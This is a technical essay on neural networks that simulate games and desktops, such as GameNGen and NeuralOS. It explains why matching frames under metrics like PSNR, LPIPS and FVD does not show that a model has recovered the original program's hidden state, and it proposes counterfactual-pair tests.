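# Visual similarity and recovery of the original mechanism in learned interactive environments

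## The parts of an interactive program and what a learned copy may share with it

A learned environment is a neural network that takes a user's key presses or mouse movements and produces the next frames of a game or desktop, replacing the program that would normally draw them. Researchers record the original program in use and train the network to continue the recordings. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example, GameNGen, which was trained on the 1993 shooter DOOM. A person can play it at 20 frames per second with none of DOOM's own code running. *NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for an Ubuntu Linux desktop.

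A learned copy's frames can look very much like the original's. In short clips, human raters could barely tell GameNGen from DOOM. This similarity does not establish whether the network also stores what the original stores and follows the same rules, and the answer depends on how strictly one defines "the same".

### The game loop

Almost every game runs on a loop. *Game Loop*, a chapter of the textbook *Game Programming Patterns*, reduces it to three calls: processInput() handles whatever the player has pressed since the last pass, update() advances the game by one step, and render() draws the result. The loop does not wait for the player, so monsters keep moving even when nobody touches the keyboard. The main difference with a word processor is that it waits for an event before doing anything.

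A game can update and draw at different rates. A common design advances the game in fixed time steps and draws whenever the machine can, so several updates may happen between frames. If the call to render() were deleted, the game would still run, but it would draw nothing.

*From Pixels to States* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned game environments, gives an example from the action game *Black Myth: Wukong*. When the player presses the attack key, the engine first reads the character's stamina, the cooldowns (waiting times before a move becomes available again) and the boss's position and animation phase. The combat rules then determine the outcome, such as a miss or damage, before the engine draws anything.

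### States, actions, rules and frames

A small invented game illustrates the formal parts. A corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5 on the wall. The player starts in cell 0, and a chest stands in cell 5. An alcove above cell 2 holds a key, which the player takes immediately on stepping up into the alcove. The direct path to the chest bypasses the alcove. The chest opens only for a player who has taken the key. The screen shows only the player's current cell, with no inventory or key icon, so two players at the closed chest, one with the key and one without, see identical frames. When both press "open", their next frames differ.

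Valevski and colleagues define an interactive environment by five components and say what each one is in DOOM. The last column gives the same components for the key-and-chest game.

| Component | In DOOM | In the key-and-chest game |
|---|---|---|
| S, the states | contents of the program's dynamic memory | the player's place, whether the player has the key, whether the chest is open |
| A, the actions | key presses | left, right, up, down, open, wait |
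| p, the transition probability | the program's logic, including any randomness | the rules for moving, for taking the key and for opening the chest |
| V, the rendering function | the game's rendering logic | the code that draws the present cell |
| O, the observations | the pixels on the screen | a picture of one cell |

The transition probability p is the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. It is a probability because some programs draw random numbers or depend on timing. The key-and-chest game is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, so its p is simply a rule for determining the next state. S, p and V make up the mechanism of the original program.

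V takes a state and returns a frame, losing some information. The key-and-chest game has twenty reachable states (six with no key, seven with the key and a closed chest, and seven with the key and an open chest) but only eight different frames. Hidden state is the part of the state that the current frame does not show. At the closed chest, whether the player has the key is hidden.

Much of a desktop's state is not visible on the screen. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a test of how well models follow changes on a computer screen, treats a screenshot as a rendering of a much larger state that includes the visible windows, the clipboard, unsaved edits, files on disk and running processes. A saved document and an unsaved one may differ on the screen by a single character in the title bar.

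### What training compares

To collect recordings, Valevski and colleagues first trained a software agent to play DOOM and saved its sessions throughout training, starting with random play. They then trained Stable Diffusion, an existing image generator that removes noise from a picture in steps, on 70 million examples from these sessions. The model learned to predict the next frame from the last 64 frames and the last 64 actions, a context window of a little over three seconds.

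The model was trained with teacher forcing, which means it always received the true past frames. During play it has to continue from its own generated frames, in a run called a rollout.

In symbols, the model is a distribution q(oₙ | o₍<n₎, a₍≤n₎): the next frame given all earlier frames and all actions so far. The general objective is to minimise

E[D(oᵢ^q, oᵢ^p)],

where oᵢ^q is a frame from the model, oᵢ^p is the corresponding frame from the game, and D is some measure of distance between two observations. The average E runs over play by a given policy, that is, a given way of choosing actions. In practice GameNGen's loss works on compressed versions of the frames, but what it compares still comes from images alone.

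This formula doesn't include the program's state. S, p and V affect the score only through the frames they produce, so two networks that produce the same frames get the same score, even if they work differently inside. The policy over which the score is averaged matters just as much. If the recorded player of the key-and-chest game always fetches the key first, a model that opens the chest whether or not the player has the key gets a perfect score, because no recording shows a player trying the chest without the key.

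Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable World Model*, point out that training on pixels does not explicitly require a model to keep a persistent, structured state. *StatePlay* (2026), which describes a game model that predicts variables such as health points together with the frames, goes further and claims that datasets of frames and actions alone are insufficient for learning state transitions and game rules. That claim is too strong as a general statement. If some recorded players fetch the key and others do not, a model that ignores the visit to the alcove will predict the wrong frame at the chest in some of the recordings, which worsens its score. A model can therefore learn the rule from frames, provided that the recordings contain both cases and its input reaches back far enough to include the visit. Training on pixels rewards a model for tracking hidden state only where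 failing to track it eventually causes errors in the predicted frames.

Even a network with a component for storing state may leave it unused. NeuralOS has a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers from step to step and is meant to track the computer's state, and a separate renderer that draws the screen. When Rivard and colleagues trained the two together from scratch, the renderer did not use the recurrent network's output. Almost no training signal reached the recurrent network, so they had to train it by itself first.

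The NeuralOS team also showed that the recordings need not come from a single original program. They added a Doom icon to desktop screenshots, inserted fake double-clicks and spliced in footage of the game. NeuralOS learned to launch, play and close Doom from the desktop, although nobody had installed it there. The footage came from a real game, but no original code launched it from that desktop, so the network had no launch code to recover.

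### Where a learned environment keeps its state

A model that runs for more than a moment has to keep some information from earlier steps. Li and colleagues sort existing systems by whether they keep it in the frames, in learned internal numbers, or in explicit variables.

GameNGen carries state in frames, as do DIAMOND and Oasis, two other neural game simulators. In *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write this arrangement as Sₜ ≈ Oₜ₋ₖ:ₜ, meaning that the most recent observations serve as the state. For large video generators they write Sₜ ≡ O₁:ₜ, meaning that the state is the entire history of frames. This works as long as the available frames determine everything that matters next. DOOM comes fairly close to meeting this condition because health and ammunition are always on screen, and Valevski and colleagues suspect that GameNGen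 fills many of the remaining gaps with good guesses, for instance about whether the enemies in an area are already dead. In the key-and-chest game, however, a player can wait at the chest until the alcove has dropped out of the context window, and then no original frame in the window shows whether the player has the key.

A recurrent design replaces the window with a set of learned numbers, usually called latents, and updates them at every step from their previous values, the new observation and the last action. NeuralOS and GameGAN, an earlier network that simulated *Pac-Man*, both work this way. In principle, such a model need not lose track of the key after a fixed time. It also needs no labels for the state, but nobody has chosen what the latents represent, so finding out takes separate work. Li and colleagues consider learned latents unreliable where a visible change has an invisible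 cause, as when the same blow kills one enemy but only wounds another that has more health left.

A paper's notation does not always show which design it uses. *Neural Computers* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its models of terminals and desktops with two equations, hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, uₜ) and xₜ₊₁ ~ G(hₜ), where xₜ is the current frame and uₜ is the user's input. In the prototypes, the running state hₜ consists of the video model's own compressed frames, although F looks like update() and G looks like render().

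Explicit variables are easier to inspect. *MASS* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a schema, a declared list of the things in a game and the fields that describe them. A *Snake* world with 1,024 players has 5,121 records: one for the game as a whole, one for each snake, and 4,096 for regions that may hold food. A learned "Logic Engine" predicts the next records, and a separate learned renderer draws them for any camera. In Huang and colleagues' system, a coding agent writes the rules as ordinary programs, and a neural network handles only the drawing.

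If MASS holds a correct list of snake positions, it does so because its designers declared a field for them and trained the Logic Engine on recorded values. Such systems are useful, but they are not evidence that a network trained only on frames and actions, as GameNGen was, would learn the original program's state.

### Five claims about a copy

The claim that a network "has learned the game" can mean any of five things, listed below from weakest to strongest. Each includes the ones before it.

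1. Matching frames: given the actions from recorded play, the copy's frames look like the recorded ones.
2. Behavioural equivalence: from the same start, the copy gives the same frames as the original for every possible sequence of actions (or, if the original has randomness, the same frames with the same probabilities).
3. Equivalent state: every internal state that the copy can reach corresponds to one state of the original, and the correspondence holds after every action. Labels and encoding may differ, and several internal states may stand for one original state.
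4. Same division of work: the copy settles outcomes in one part and draws them in another, with the boundary where the original has it.
5. Same program: the code, with its data structures and procedures, is the same.

For a copy of a deterministic program to have equivalent state, there must be a translation φ from the copy's states z to the original's states such that φ(f′(z, a)) = f(φ(z), a) for every action a, where f is the original's transition rule and f′ is the copy's. Both must also draw the same picture from corresponding states, so that V′(z) = V(φ(z)).

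Two short programs for the key-and-chest game show how far behaviour leaves the code open. Both use the same function move() for walking and the same render(place, chest_open) for drawing. The flag program starts with has_key set to False:

```
update(action):
    if action == "open" and place == 5 and has_key:
        chest_open = True
    place = move(place, action)
    if place == "alcove":
        has_key = True
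```

The list program has no such flag. It starts with an empty list and writes down every move, together with the place where the player made it:

```
update(action):
    if action == "open" and place == 5 and (2, "up") in moves:
        chest_open = True
    moves.append((place, action))
    place = move(place, action)
```

Stepping up from cell 2 is the only way into the alcove, so the flag is True exactly when the list contains that step. A translation φ therefore exists (any list with the step in it counts as "has the key"), and the list program has an equivalent state. It also divides the work as the flag program does. The programs still differ, because the flag program moves among twenty states, while the list program's memory grows with every action and never returns to an earlier condition. Playing them cannot reveal this difference, since every sequence of actions gives the same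 frames in both.

Small changes to the list program distinguish most of the other claims. If update() only adds to the list, and render() replays the whole list to work out where the player stands and whether the chest is open, the frames stay the same, but all the rules are now in the renderer and the division of work is gone. If the original list program instead keeps only the last 64 entries, it still matches every recording in which the player goes briskly from the alcove to the chest, but it fails when a player waits there for 64 steps. This second version has matching frames without behavioural equivalence, and is a simplified example of a model that carries its state in a window of frames.

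Behavioural equivalence and equivalent state are more closely related. Consider a deterministic original in which every stored difference can eventually affect the screen. If two histories leave an exactly equivalent copy in the same internal state, they have the same future in the copy and therefore in the original, so they lead to the same original state. Behavioural equivalence then guarantees that the translation φ exists. φ is no longer guaranteed if S means all of DOOM's dynamic memory, which can hold a lot of data that never affects a frame. Finite testing also cannot establish equivalence for all action sequences without further assumptions, so evidence about a network's internal state is still useful in its own right.

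NeuralOS shows why a two-part architecture is weak evidence that a learned copy divides work as the original program does. Rivard and colleagues modeled its two parts on an operating system's kernel and desktop renderer. But they pretrained the recurrent part, which corresponds to the kernel, to predict frames. By itself, it already produces blurry frames that lack a cursor but show the right folder opening, so it does a good part of the drawing.

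### Who needs which claim

Matching frames may be nearly enough for a player, if the match holds during rollouts and across the actions people actually take in the game. Valevski and colleagues say their end goal is a simulation for human players. But some of the rules also have to be right, because a player who fetches the key will notice if the chest stays shut.

Training an agent in a learned copy requires behavioural equivalence, at least over the actions the agent will explore. Rivard and colleagues suggest NeuralOS as a safe place to train and evaluate agents that operate computers, since no real commands run there. But an agent in training tries things that no recorded user did, and it will exploit whatever increases its reward. If a chest needs a key in the original game but opens without one in the copy, the agent learns to skip the key and then fails in the original.

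An archivist who wants visitors to be able to play an old game in fifty years also needs behavioural equivalence, including the rare glitches. Someone who analyses software to explain a bug or predict the effect of a change has to know what the program stores and where it determines outcomes, so they need equivalent state and often the same division of work. A readable program serves that purpose better than a network that outputs frames. *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) requires AI agents to build a working replica of a web game and write a list of its rules. The agents can send actions to the game and receive screenshots, but they cannot see its code. The benchmark scores the rules, the implementation and the appearance separately. A historian who wants to know whether the original programmers wrote the key check as a flag or as a search through a list needs the source code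 or the compiled program, because both versions play the same.

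## What a match between frames shows

Developers of learned environments mostly report how closely generated frames resemble recorded ones, usually using PSNR, LPIPS, FVD or people who compare clips side by side. How much a good result shows depends on what the measure compares and on whether the model predicted from recorded past frames or from frames it had generated itself.

### What each measure compares

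PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares a generated frame with the original frame pixel by pixel. For colour values from 0 to 255 it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels. The unit is the decibel, and higher is better. A PSNR of 29.43 corresponds to a typical error of about 8.6 colour levels per pixel, but the average hides where the error lies. A frame gets the same score if 99% of its pixels are perfect and the other 1% are off by 86 levels. In a frame of 320 × 240 pixels, that 1% is a patch of about 28 × 28, large enough for a distant monster.

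LPIPS compares the same pair of frames after passing both through a neural network that has already learned to recognise images. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a model of first-person shooters, gives the formula

LPIPS(x, x̂) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷˡᵢⱼ − yˡᵢⱼ)‖².

Here y and ŷ are the network's activations for the original frame x and the generated frame x̂, at layer l and position (i, j). H and W are the layer's height and width, and w weights each channel. A lower LPIPS score is better. According to *SCOPE*, LPIPS follows human perception of blur and structural damage much more closely than PSNR does.

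FVD, the Fréchet video distance, doesn't pair frames at all. It passes a collection of real clips and a collection of generated clips through a video-recognition network, and summarises each collection by the mean μ and the covariance Σ of its features:

FVD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½),

with r for real, g for generated and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better, and the distance is zero when both collections have the same mean and covariance, no matter which clip followed which actions. Imagine a copy of the key-and-chest game that opens the chest for twenty players without the key and keeps it shut for twenty players who have it. If the clips are too short to include the visit to the alcove, the collection as a whole looks just like the original's, and FVD gives no sign of the error.

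In a side-by-side test, people watch a real clip and a generated one and say which is real, so guessing gives 50% correct on average. They watch play that somebody else produced, so they can't test, for example, whether a chest opens without its key.

Researchers can compute PSNR and LPIPS under teacher forcing or in a rollout. Errors can carry over into later frames in a rollout, because the tester replays only the recorded actions, but not under teacher forcing. *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (2026) reports a rollout test of a simulator for surgical robots. The researchers replayed the actions of 12 suturing episodes held out from training, compared every generated frame with its real counterpart by PSNR and LPIPS, and used FVD to assess the look of the video as a whole.

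### GameNGen's results

Later papers still compare their models with GameNGen, an early example released in 2024. The automatic player that supplied its training data learned DOOM over 50 million steps. Valevski and colleagues chose the player's rewards to get varied recordings. It earned 1,000 points for killing an enemy, 500 for finding a secret, 100 for picking up an item and a bonus for entering a new area, and it lost 5,000 for dying. They also made it hold each action for four frames so its movements looked smoother and more human.

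The main results come from quite different set-ups:

| Measure | Past frames | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | true | one predicted frame in each of 2,048 held-out recordings | 29.43 |
| LPIPS | true | the same | 0.249 |
| FVD | the model's own | 512 held-out recordings, 16 frames (0.8 seconds) | 114.02 |
| FVD | the model's own | the same, 32 frames (1.6 seconds) | 186.23 |
| Ten human raters | the model's own | clips of 1.6 seconds | picked the real game 58% of the time |
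| Ten human raters | the model's own | clips of 3.2 seconds | 60% |
| Human raters | the model's own, after 5 to 10 minutes of play | 150 comparisons of 3-second clips | 50% |

A PSNR of 29.43 is about that of a JPEG image saved at a quality setting of 20 to 30. This figure is for a single frame predicted from the true previous frames. On 2,048 recordings of people playing, a model trained on the automatic player's data scored 25.06 for the first frame and 19.02 after three seconds of rollout, a fourfold increase in squared error.

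The rollouts keep their picture quality only because the team added random noise to the past frames during training, which taught the network to correct flawed input. Without the noise, quality collapsed after 10 to 20 frames, as small errors in one generated frame made the next one worse. A test of one frame under teacher forcing can't show whether a model has this weakness, because the model never receives its own generated frames as input.

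The raters' results are good evidence that GameNGen looks like DOOM for a few seconds at a time. The 50% figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way, if each of the 150 comparisons received one verdict. More importantly, the authors could often pick out the real game within a few seconds because they knew the simulation's weaknesses. Raters who don't know where to look can therefore score at chance even when the simulation has faults that an informed viewer would spot at once.

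Raters can also be biased by knowing too much about the models they judge. In *Kuration SDK* (2026), a study of how to select training data for a Counter-Strike model, the authors served as the raters and knew which selection strategy had produced each model. They acknowledge that their expectations may have influenced their verdicts, and they know of no labelled benchmark for playability in their setting.

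One of GameNGen's smaller experiments shows that a model can draw a game well without reproducing its rules. Valevski and colleagues trained a version on 1 million examples instead of 70 million. It drew unfamiliar viewpoints well, but its monsters could not be killed. With 10 million examples, both detail and consistency improved.

### What newer models report

Later models often report better scores, but comparing scores from different papers means little unless the recordings, frame rate and set-up match. *Scalable Generative Game Engine* (2026) reports a PSNR of 35.8 and an LPIPS of 0.087 for its driving simulation, and its table lists GameNGen at 32.1 and 0.142. The GameNGen paper's main figures are worse, at 29.43 and 0.249. It also reports 32.58 and 0.198 for a test on recordings at 35 frames per second, where successive frames probably differ less and are easier to predict.

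The same paper shows pictures of a character landing exactly on the edge of a platform and treats the landing as a demonstration that the model respects collision boundaries. However, many incorrect collision rules could also produce a single correct landing.

*PlayGen2* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison because it tests two designs on the same Doom map. The PlayGen2 model maintains an explicit 3D record of walls, monsters and the player, and a separate network draws the frames. Its predecessor, PlayGen, relies only on its own past frames. All the scores below come from rollouts on the training map. SSIM, another score for paired frames, is based on local image structure, and higher is better.

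| Simulated time | Model | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | PlayGen | 19.3 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1097.5 |
| 1 minute | PlayGen2 | 18.3 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1302.7 |
| 5 minutes | PlayGen | 16.1 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 2386.9 |
| 5 minutes | PlayGen2 | 19.4 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1298.3 |
| 10 minutes | PlayGen2 | 17.3 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 1261.9 |

After one minute, the model without a stored map has better PSNR, LPIPS and FVD scores. The difference is small (PlayGen2's PSNR changes by more than a point between the first and fifth minutes), and the scores can't be used to tell which model keeps a record of the world. By the fifth minute, PlayGen's video has visibly degraded and every score is worse.

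The paired scores also measure slightly different things for the two models. For PlayGen2, the team took the camera's path from the model's own rollout and rendered the reference frames along it in the real engine. If PlayGen2 moves the player too far, the reference therefore moves too far as well. PlayGen received only the actions, so its score drops both when the picture looks wrong and when the player ends up in a different place from the reference.

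Different kinds of errors can get nearly the same similarity scores. On unfamiliar maps, PlayGen2 follows the layout it receives but renders the walls in the style of its training map. After ten minutes, it has a PSNR of 16.1 and an LPIPS of 0.66, almost the same as PlayGen's degraded video on the familiar map (16.1 and 0.69).

*StatePlay* offers the clearest case of equal looks and unequal rules. Its team took ReactiveGWM, a model that predicts only frames, trained it further on the same *Street Fighter 3* recordings as their own model, and tested both on 100 clips:

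| | ReactiveGWM | StatePlay |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.376 | 0.378 |
| LPIPS | 0.439 | 0.424 |
| Attacks that match the command | 100% | 95% |
| Rules followed, judged by Gemini-3.1-Pro | 63.7% | 82.3% |
| Rules followed, judged by GPT-5.5 | 59.7% | 78.3% |

In one of ReactiveGWM's clips, an opponent with no health left keeps standing and attacking. In another, the player's health reaches zero and the player celebrates a victory. The two vision-language models used as judges make mistakes, but they were given reference images from the real game, and both measured the gap at 18.6 points. SSIM and LPIPS miss this gap. A fighter who should be lying on the floor takes up only part of the picture, and the rest of the frame can still be right. Rare events don't explain the miss, because the test clips cover wins, losses and special moves evenly.

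Running for a long time without visual decay doesn't show that a model has recovered the original mechanism either. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) discusses Incantation, a model of *Elden Ring* that takes plain-language commands and keeps a stable FVD over two hours. The paper points out that FVD measures whether the video's appearance stays stable, not whether the game's state persists. In its example, a health bar can look convincing and display the wrong value.

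### How little memory a good score requires

GameNGen's team also tested how much the length of the context window matters. They trained seven models that differed only in how many past frames and actions they received, and scored each on 8,912 test examples:

| Past frames | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 20.94 | 22.03 | 22.26 | 22.26 | 22.28 | 22.31 | 22.36 |
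| LPIPS | 0.358 | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.295 |

(These models had shorter training and an unimproved decoder, the part that turns compressed frames back into pixels. Their scores are therefore not comparable with 29.43.)

The second frame helps a lot, presumably because a single still picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Speed is hidden state too, but it affects almost every frame, so a model that lacks it makes worse predictions almost all the time. Going from 4 frames to 64 extends the window from a fifth of a second to more than three seconds but adds only 0.10 to the PSNR. The typical error drops from about 19.7 to 19.4 colour levels.

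A model that receives only the last fifth of a second scores almost as well as one that receives sixteen times as much. Few frames in the recordings may depend on anything older, or the network may have failed to learn to use the longer window. Valevski and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and suspect that longer contexts would need a different architecture or training scheme, but the table is consistent with both.

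Yet GameNGen keeps track of some things for minutes, partly because the numbers at the bottom of the screen serve as memory. Suppose the display shows 50 bullets and the player fires. The model draws a frame with 49, and this frame becomes part of its input for the next step. When the player fires again, the model needs only the latest frames to arrive at 48. The frame showing 50 soon drops out of the input window, but each new frame shows the current total. Health works the same way.

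This works only for what the screen shows. GameNGen fills the other gaps with guesses, which can reverse cause and effect. The automatic player usually fired when enemies were around, so if a human player keeps shooting in an empty room, GameNGen may produce an enemy. DOOM has no rule that shooting makes enemies appear, but a model that follows such a rule does well on the recordings. The team also reports errors in places the automatic player never explored, and says it is easy to create situations where three seconds of history aren't enough.

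NeuralOS learned a similar false rule. When Rivard and colleagues trained it only on recordings made by an AI agent, it closed windows as soon as the cursor moved towards the close button, without a click. The agent had rarely moved the cursor there except to close a window. The researchers added recordings of random mouse and keyboard input to break the association.

### A wrong rule that affects one frame in a thousand

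The key-and-chest game shows how small the penalty for a wrong rule can be. Suppose 1,000 people play for 100 frames each, giving 100,000 recorded frames. Twenty players go to the chest without the key, press "open" with five frames left, and then wait. In the original game, the chest stays shut. Everyone else who tries the chest has the key.

If a copy of the environment always opens the chest, its rollout shows an open chest in the last five frames of those twenty recordings, and every other frame is correct. That makes 20 × 5 = 100 wrong frames, or 0.1% of the total.

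Under teacher forcing the error is smaller still. The copy draws one wrong frame when the player presses "open". For the next step it receives the true frame, in which the chest is shut, and since the player is now only waiting, it correctly draws a shut chest. Each of the twenty recordings contributes one wrong frame, so the total is 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%. (If the players pressed "open" again at every step, the copy would be wrong all five times and the figure would return to 0.1%.)

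Averaging over pixels makes the measured error even smaller. If the chest fills 1% of the picture, one pixel in every 100,000 in the rollout is wrong, yet the copy is wrong about every player who tested the rule. Accuracy of 99.9% on recorded play does not imply that the copy has recovered the game's state, because the remaining 0.1% can contain every case in which the rule mattered. Exact prediction for all possible sequences of actions would imply it.

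### A poor match with the right rules

A bad score does not prove that the rules are wrong. GameNGen's rollouts often diverge from the recording after a few steps, which Valevski and colleagues attribute mostly to small differences in movement speed that accumulate over frames. If the simulated player is half a metre further down the corridor than the recorded player, edges throughout the picture shift and PSNR falls, even though the corridor, monsters and weapon may all behave correctly. The team therefore used FVD to evaluate its rollouts.

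A second faulty copy of the key-and-chest game applies every rule correctly but shows each result one frame late. If the screen changes at 30 of the 100 steps, 30% of its frames are wrong. That is 300 times worse than the copy with the broken lock, but a player who wanted the key to matter would much prefer it. Even a perfect copy may not match a particular recording if the original draws random numbers, because two runs of the original with the same key presses can differ.

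Desktop software responds after an unpredictable delay, which makes it harder to compare frames. Rivard and colleagues selected 730 moments at which the screen changed substantially, such as the opening of an application, and sorted them into 73 kinds. NeuralOS produced a frame of the right kind in 37.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% for always guessing the most common kind. But Firefox can take up to 30 frames to open, so a miss may be a correct response at a slightly different moment, and the score doesn't distinguish these from wrong responses. Telling them apart requires access to the state itself, which is one reason why the state predictions of MASS, the multiplayer *Snake* model, are scored separately from its pictures.

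### Convincing screens without a program

Rivard and colleagues showed people pairs of clips of the same user session, one from NeuralOS and one from a real Ubuntu desktop. For sessions of up to 20 seconds, viewers were only slightly better than chance at picking out the real one. The team repeated the test with the bottom 40 pixels cut off, because the disk-space counter there tends to fluctuate in the generated version. NeuralOS has no disk to read that number from, so it keeps generating a plausible one.

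In the extreme case, NeuralOS learned a Doom application from spliced footage, although the desktop had no Doom program. Even if NeuralOS matched the spliced recordings perfectly, it would be false to conclude that the network had recovered the desktop's original program.

NeuralOS learned a rule here, that double-clicking the icon starts the game, but the rule describes how the researchers edited their recordings. GameNGen's team obtained a rule in the same way when they trained a version on *Chrome Dino*, a simple browser game. They joined randomly chosen pairs of sessions end to end, and the model learned to start a new game by itself whenever the old one ended. Frames from a real program and frames from an edited video can be equally good training material, so a match with them doesn't show which kind the model learned from.

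Comparing frames is more informative when the tester picks a moment at which something hidden has to become visible. Rivard and colleagues created a folder in NeuralOS, closed the file manager, waited, reopened it and compared only the small area where the folder's icon should appear. After 64, 128 and 256 frames, the folder was there in 52%, 60% and 62% of the trials. In control trials without a new folder, the area was correctly empty at least 97% of the time. The training examples for this task had a delay of only 8 frames, and the model never trained on stretches longer than 64, so its recurrent network carries some information about the folder for much longer than it was trained to. It also loses the folder in roughly four or five trials out of ten, which is a serious fault in a file system even though the missing icon would cover only a few hundred pixels of the screen.

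## Testing for state that the screen does not show

A copy of the key-and-chest game that opens the chest whether or not the player has the key matches almost all recorded play, but two short runs can reveal the error. The player fetches the key in only one of the runs, then presses "open" at the closed chest in both.

Two runs like these form a counterfactual pair. They have the same visible frame and action but different hidden states, so their correct outcomes differ.

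### Building a pair with the original program

The most reliable way to build a pair is to run the original program in an emulator, which is software that imitates the program's original machine. An emulator can save the program's whole memory to a file and load it again later. For the key-and-chest game, the steps are:

1. Save the memory while the player stands in cell 2 without the key.
2. Play a history that includes the deciding event: up, down, then right three times. Save the memory again at the chest.
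3. Restore the save from cell 2 and play a history of the same length without the event: wait, wait, then right three times. Save again.
4. Compare the two final frames pixel by pixel and the two final memories byte by byte. The frames must be identical. The memories should differ in whether the player has the key, and in nothing else that affects the outcome.
5. Press "open" in both and record the results. These are the two required outcomes.
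6. Give the learned environment each history in turn, press "open", and count a success only if it produces both outcomes.

Restoring the same save also restores the game's timers and its random-number generator, so both histories start under the same conditions.

The tester can confirm that the key alone decides the outcome by altering the memory. The tester loads the save with the key, changes the one value that records whether the player has it, and presses "open" again. If the chest now stays shut, the key explains the difference, not anything else about the trip to the alcove. Without the source code, the tester first has to find this value by comparing the memory just before and just after the player takes the key. Repeating the comparison narrows down the bytes that changed.

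An edit alone does not make a usable pair, because the learned copy has no such byte. The copy receives only frames and actions, so its history must contain something that distinguishes the two cases. If the game had chosen a hidden prize at random before the first frame, no copy could determine which prize it was, and at best it could get the probabilities right. A copy's failure is also not evidence against it when the edit has created a state that play cannot reach, such as one where the player holds the key while the same key still lies in the alcove.

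The tester must also check the frames between the event and the test for differences that give away the hidden state. An on-screen clock could reveal it if one history took longer. Video compression could also reveal it, because it stores many frames as changes to earlier ones, so a faint trace of the alcove can survive in later frames. Taking frames directly from the emulator avoids this problem. The recorded actions need the same check.

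Exactly matching frames may be impossible to get on a desktop with a moving clock and a fluctuating disk counter. In that case, the tester can train a small classifier to guess the hidden state from the frames after the event. If it does clearly better than 50% on new pairs, the frames leak information about the hidden state.

### Choosing the delay

GameNGen's context window holds 64 frames at 20 frames a second, or 3.2 seconds. If the player with the key presses "open" as soon as they reach the chest, the frames showing the alcove are still in the window, and a model of this kind could predict the correct result from its input. If both players first wait for 60 frames, those frames and the moves into and out of the alcove are no longer in the window. The model then receives the same 64 frames and 64 actions in both runs.

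A model with no other memory must now give the chest the same probability q of opening in both runs. It is right about the player with the key with probability q and about the other player with probability 1 − q. If it draws the two outcomes independently, it gets both right with probability

q(1 − q) ≤ 25%,

and the maximum is at q = ½. A deterministic model scores zero. A pair score reliably above 25% at this delay therefore shows that the model carries the information in some other way.

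A model could store the hidden state in a recurrent network's internal numbers or in the frames it generates. After a visit to the alcove, for example, it might draw the wall in a slightly different shade and copy that shade from frame to frame, as GameNGen copies the ammunition count. To tell these apart, the tester can run the wait twice, once as a rollout and once with the original program's frames as input. The original's frames are identical in both histories, so they can't store the state.

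If a model fails after only one second, the deciding event is still in its input, and the model is not using it. This could plausibly be true of GameNGen, which barely improved when its window grew from 4 frames to 64.

A good test therefore uses several delays on both sides of the window's edge, for instance 1, 3, 4, 10 and 60 seconds. A sharp drop in accuracy between 3 and 4 seconds would suggest that the model depends on its window, while a gradual decline would suggest a memory that fades. Long delays also need a control, since the copy may fail simply because no recorded player ever stood still for a minute. The tester can check for this by pressing "left" after the same wait, which should show cell 4 whether or not the player has the key.

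The folder test that Rivard and colleagues ran on NeuralOS was a delay test of this kind. If the results with and without a new folder are independent, NeuralOS would get about 60% of pairs right after 256 frames, well above the 25% limit for a model that has lost the information.

Tests should also sometimes change the hidden state during the delay. Xie and Alanwar (2026) show why in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, using video prediction models that don't take user actions as input. They rendered scenes in which a ball disappears from view, and paired each with a scene that is identical except that the hidden region contains no ball. In some scenes, an opaque box closes over the ball, moves or stays put, and opens 0.53 to 2.93 seconds later. The control is a box that never held a ball.

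The main model tested was V-JEPA 2, which predicts a network's internal features for the missing parts of a video rather than pixels. In one of the model's three sizes, the prediction for a moving ball was closer to "present" than to "absent" in 92% of scenes just after the ball vanished, but in none about a quarter of a second later. For a ball at rest, the figure averaged 41% from half a second onwards. Copying the last view of the resting ball gave 97–98%.

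Carrying the last visible state forward works for a ball at rest or a key in a pocket because the hidden state does not change, so a copy can pass the chest test by storing one fact. A burning fuse or a monster walking behind a closed door is harder, because the copy must keep applying the rules while nothing is visible. When Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor on natural video with parts of the scene hidden from some moment onwards, it learned that a moving ball still existed, but mostly not that it kept moving. Its predictions retained the ball for 1.1 seconds, but at 0.8 seconds they were closest to a ball stopped where it was last visible in 77% of cases, and closest to a moving ball in only 18%.

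### WorldState-Bench

*State World Models* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests general video models with counterfactual pairs. Each of the 50 pairs in its benchmark, WorldState-Bench, has one starting image, one action, one rule and two hidden values that require different endings. In 42 pairs, the hidden value determines which object responds, for example whether a curtain opens or a sign lights up red. In the other eight, it determines something else, such as whether a character responds or what colour a flame is.

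An image generator produced the starting images, and a vision-language model checked them in eight rounds for objects, colours, text and other cues that reveal the hidden value. Both clips in a pair start from the same image, so the model being tested can't use the image to work out which of the two cases it is in. The check is still useful because a sign that already glows in the image, for example, would favour one ending.

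The team tested four image-to-video models and seven interactive world models, all without further training. The basic prompt, called "Rule-only", describes the scene, the action and both branches of the rule. Despite its name, it also gives the hidden value and the consequence of the branch that applies. A second version adds a sentence that explicitly states how the clip must end.

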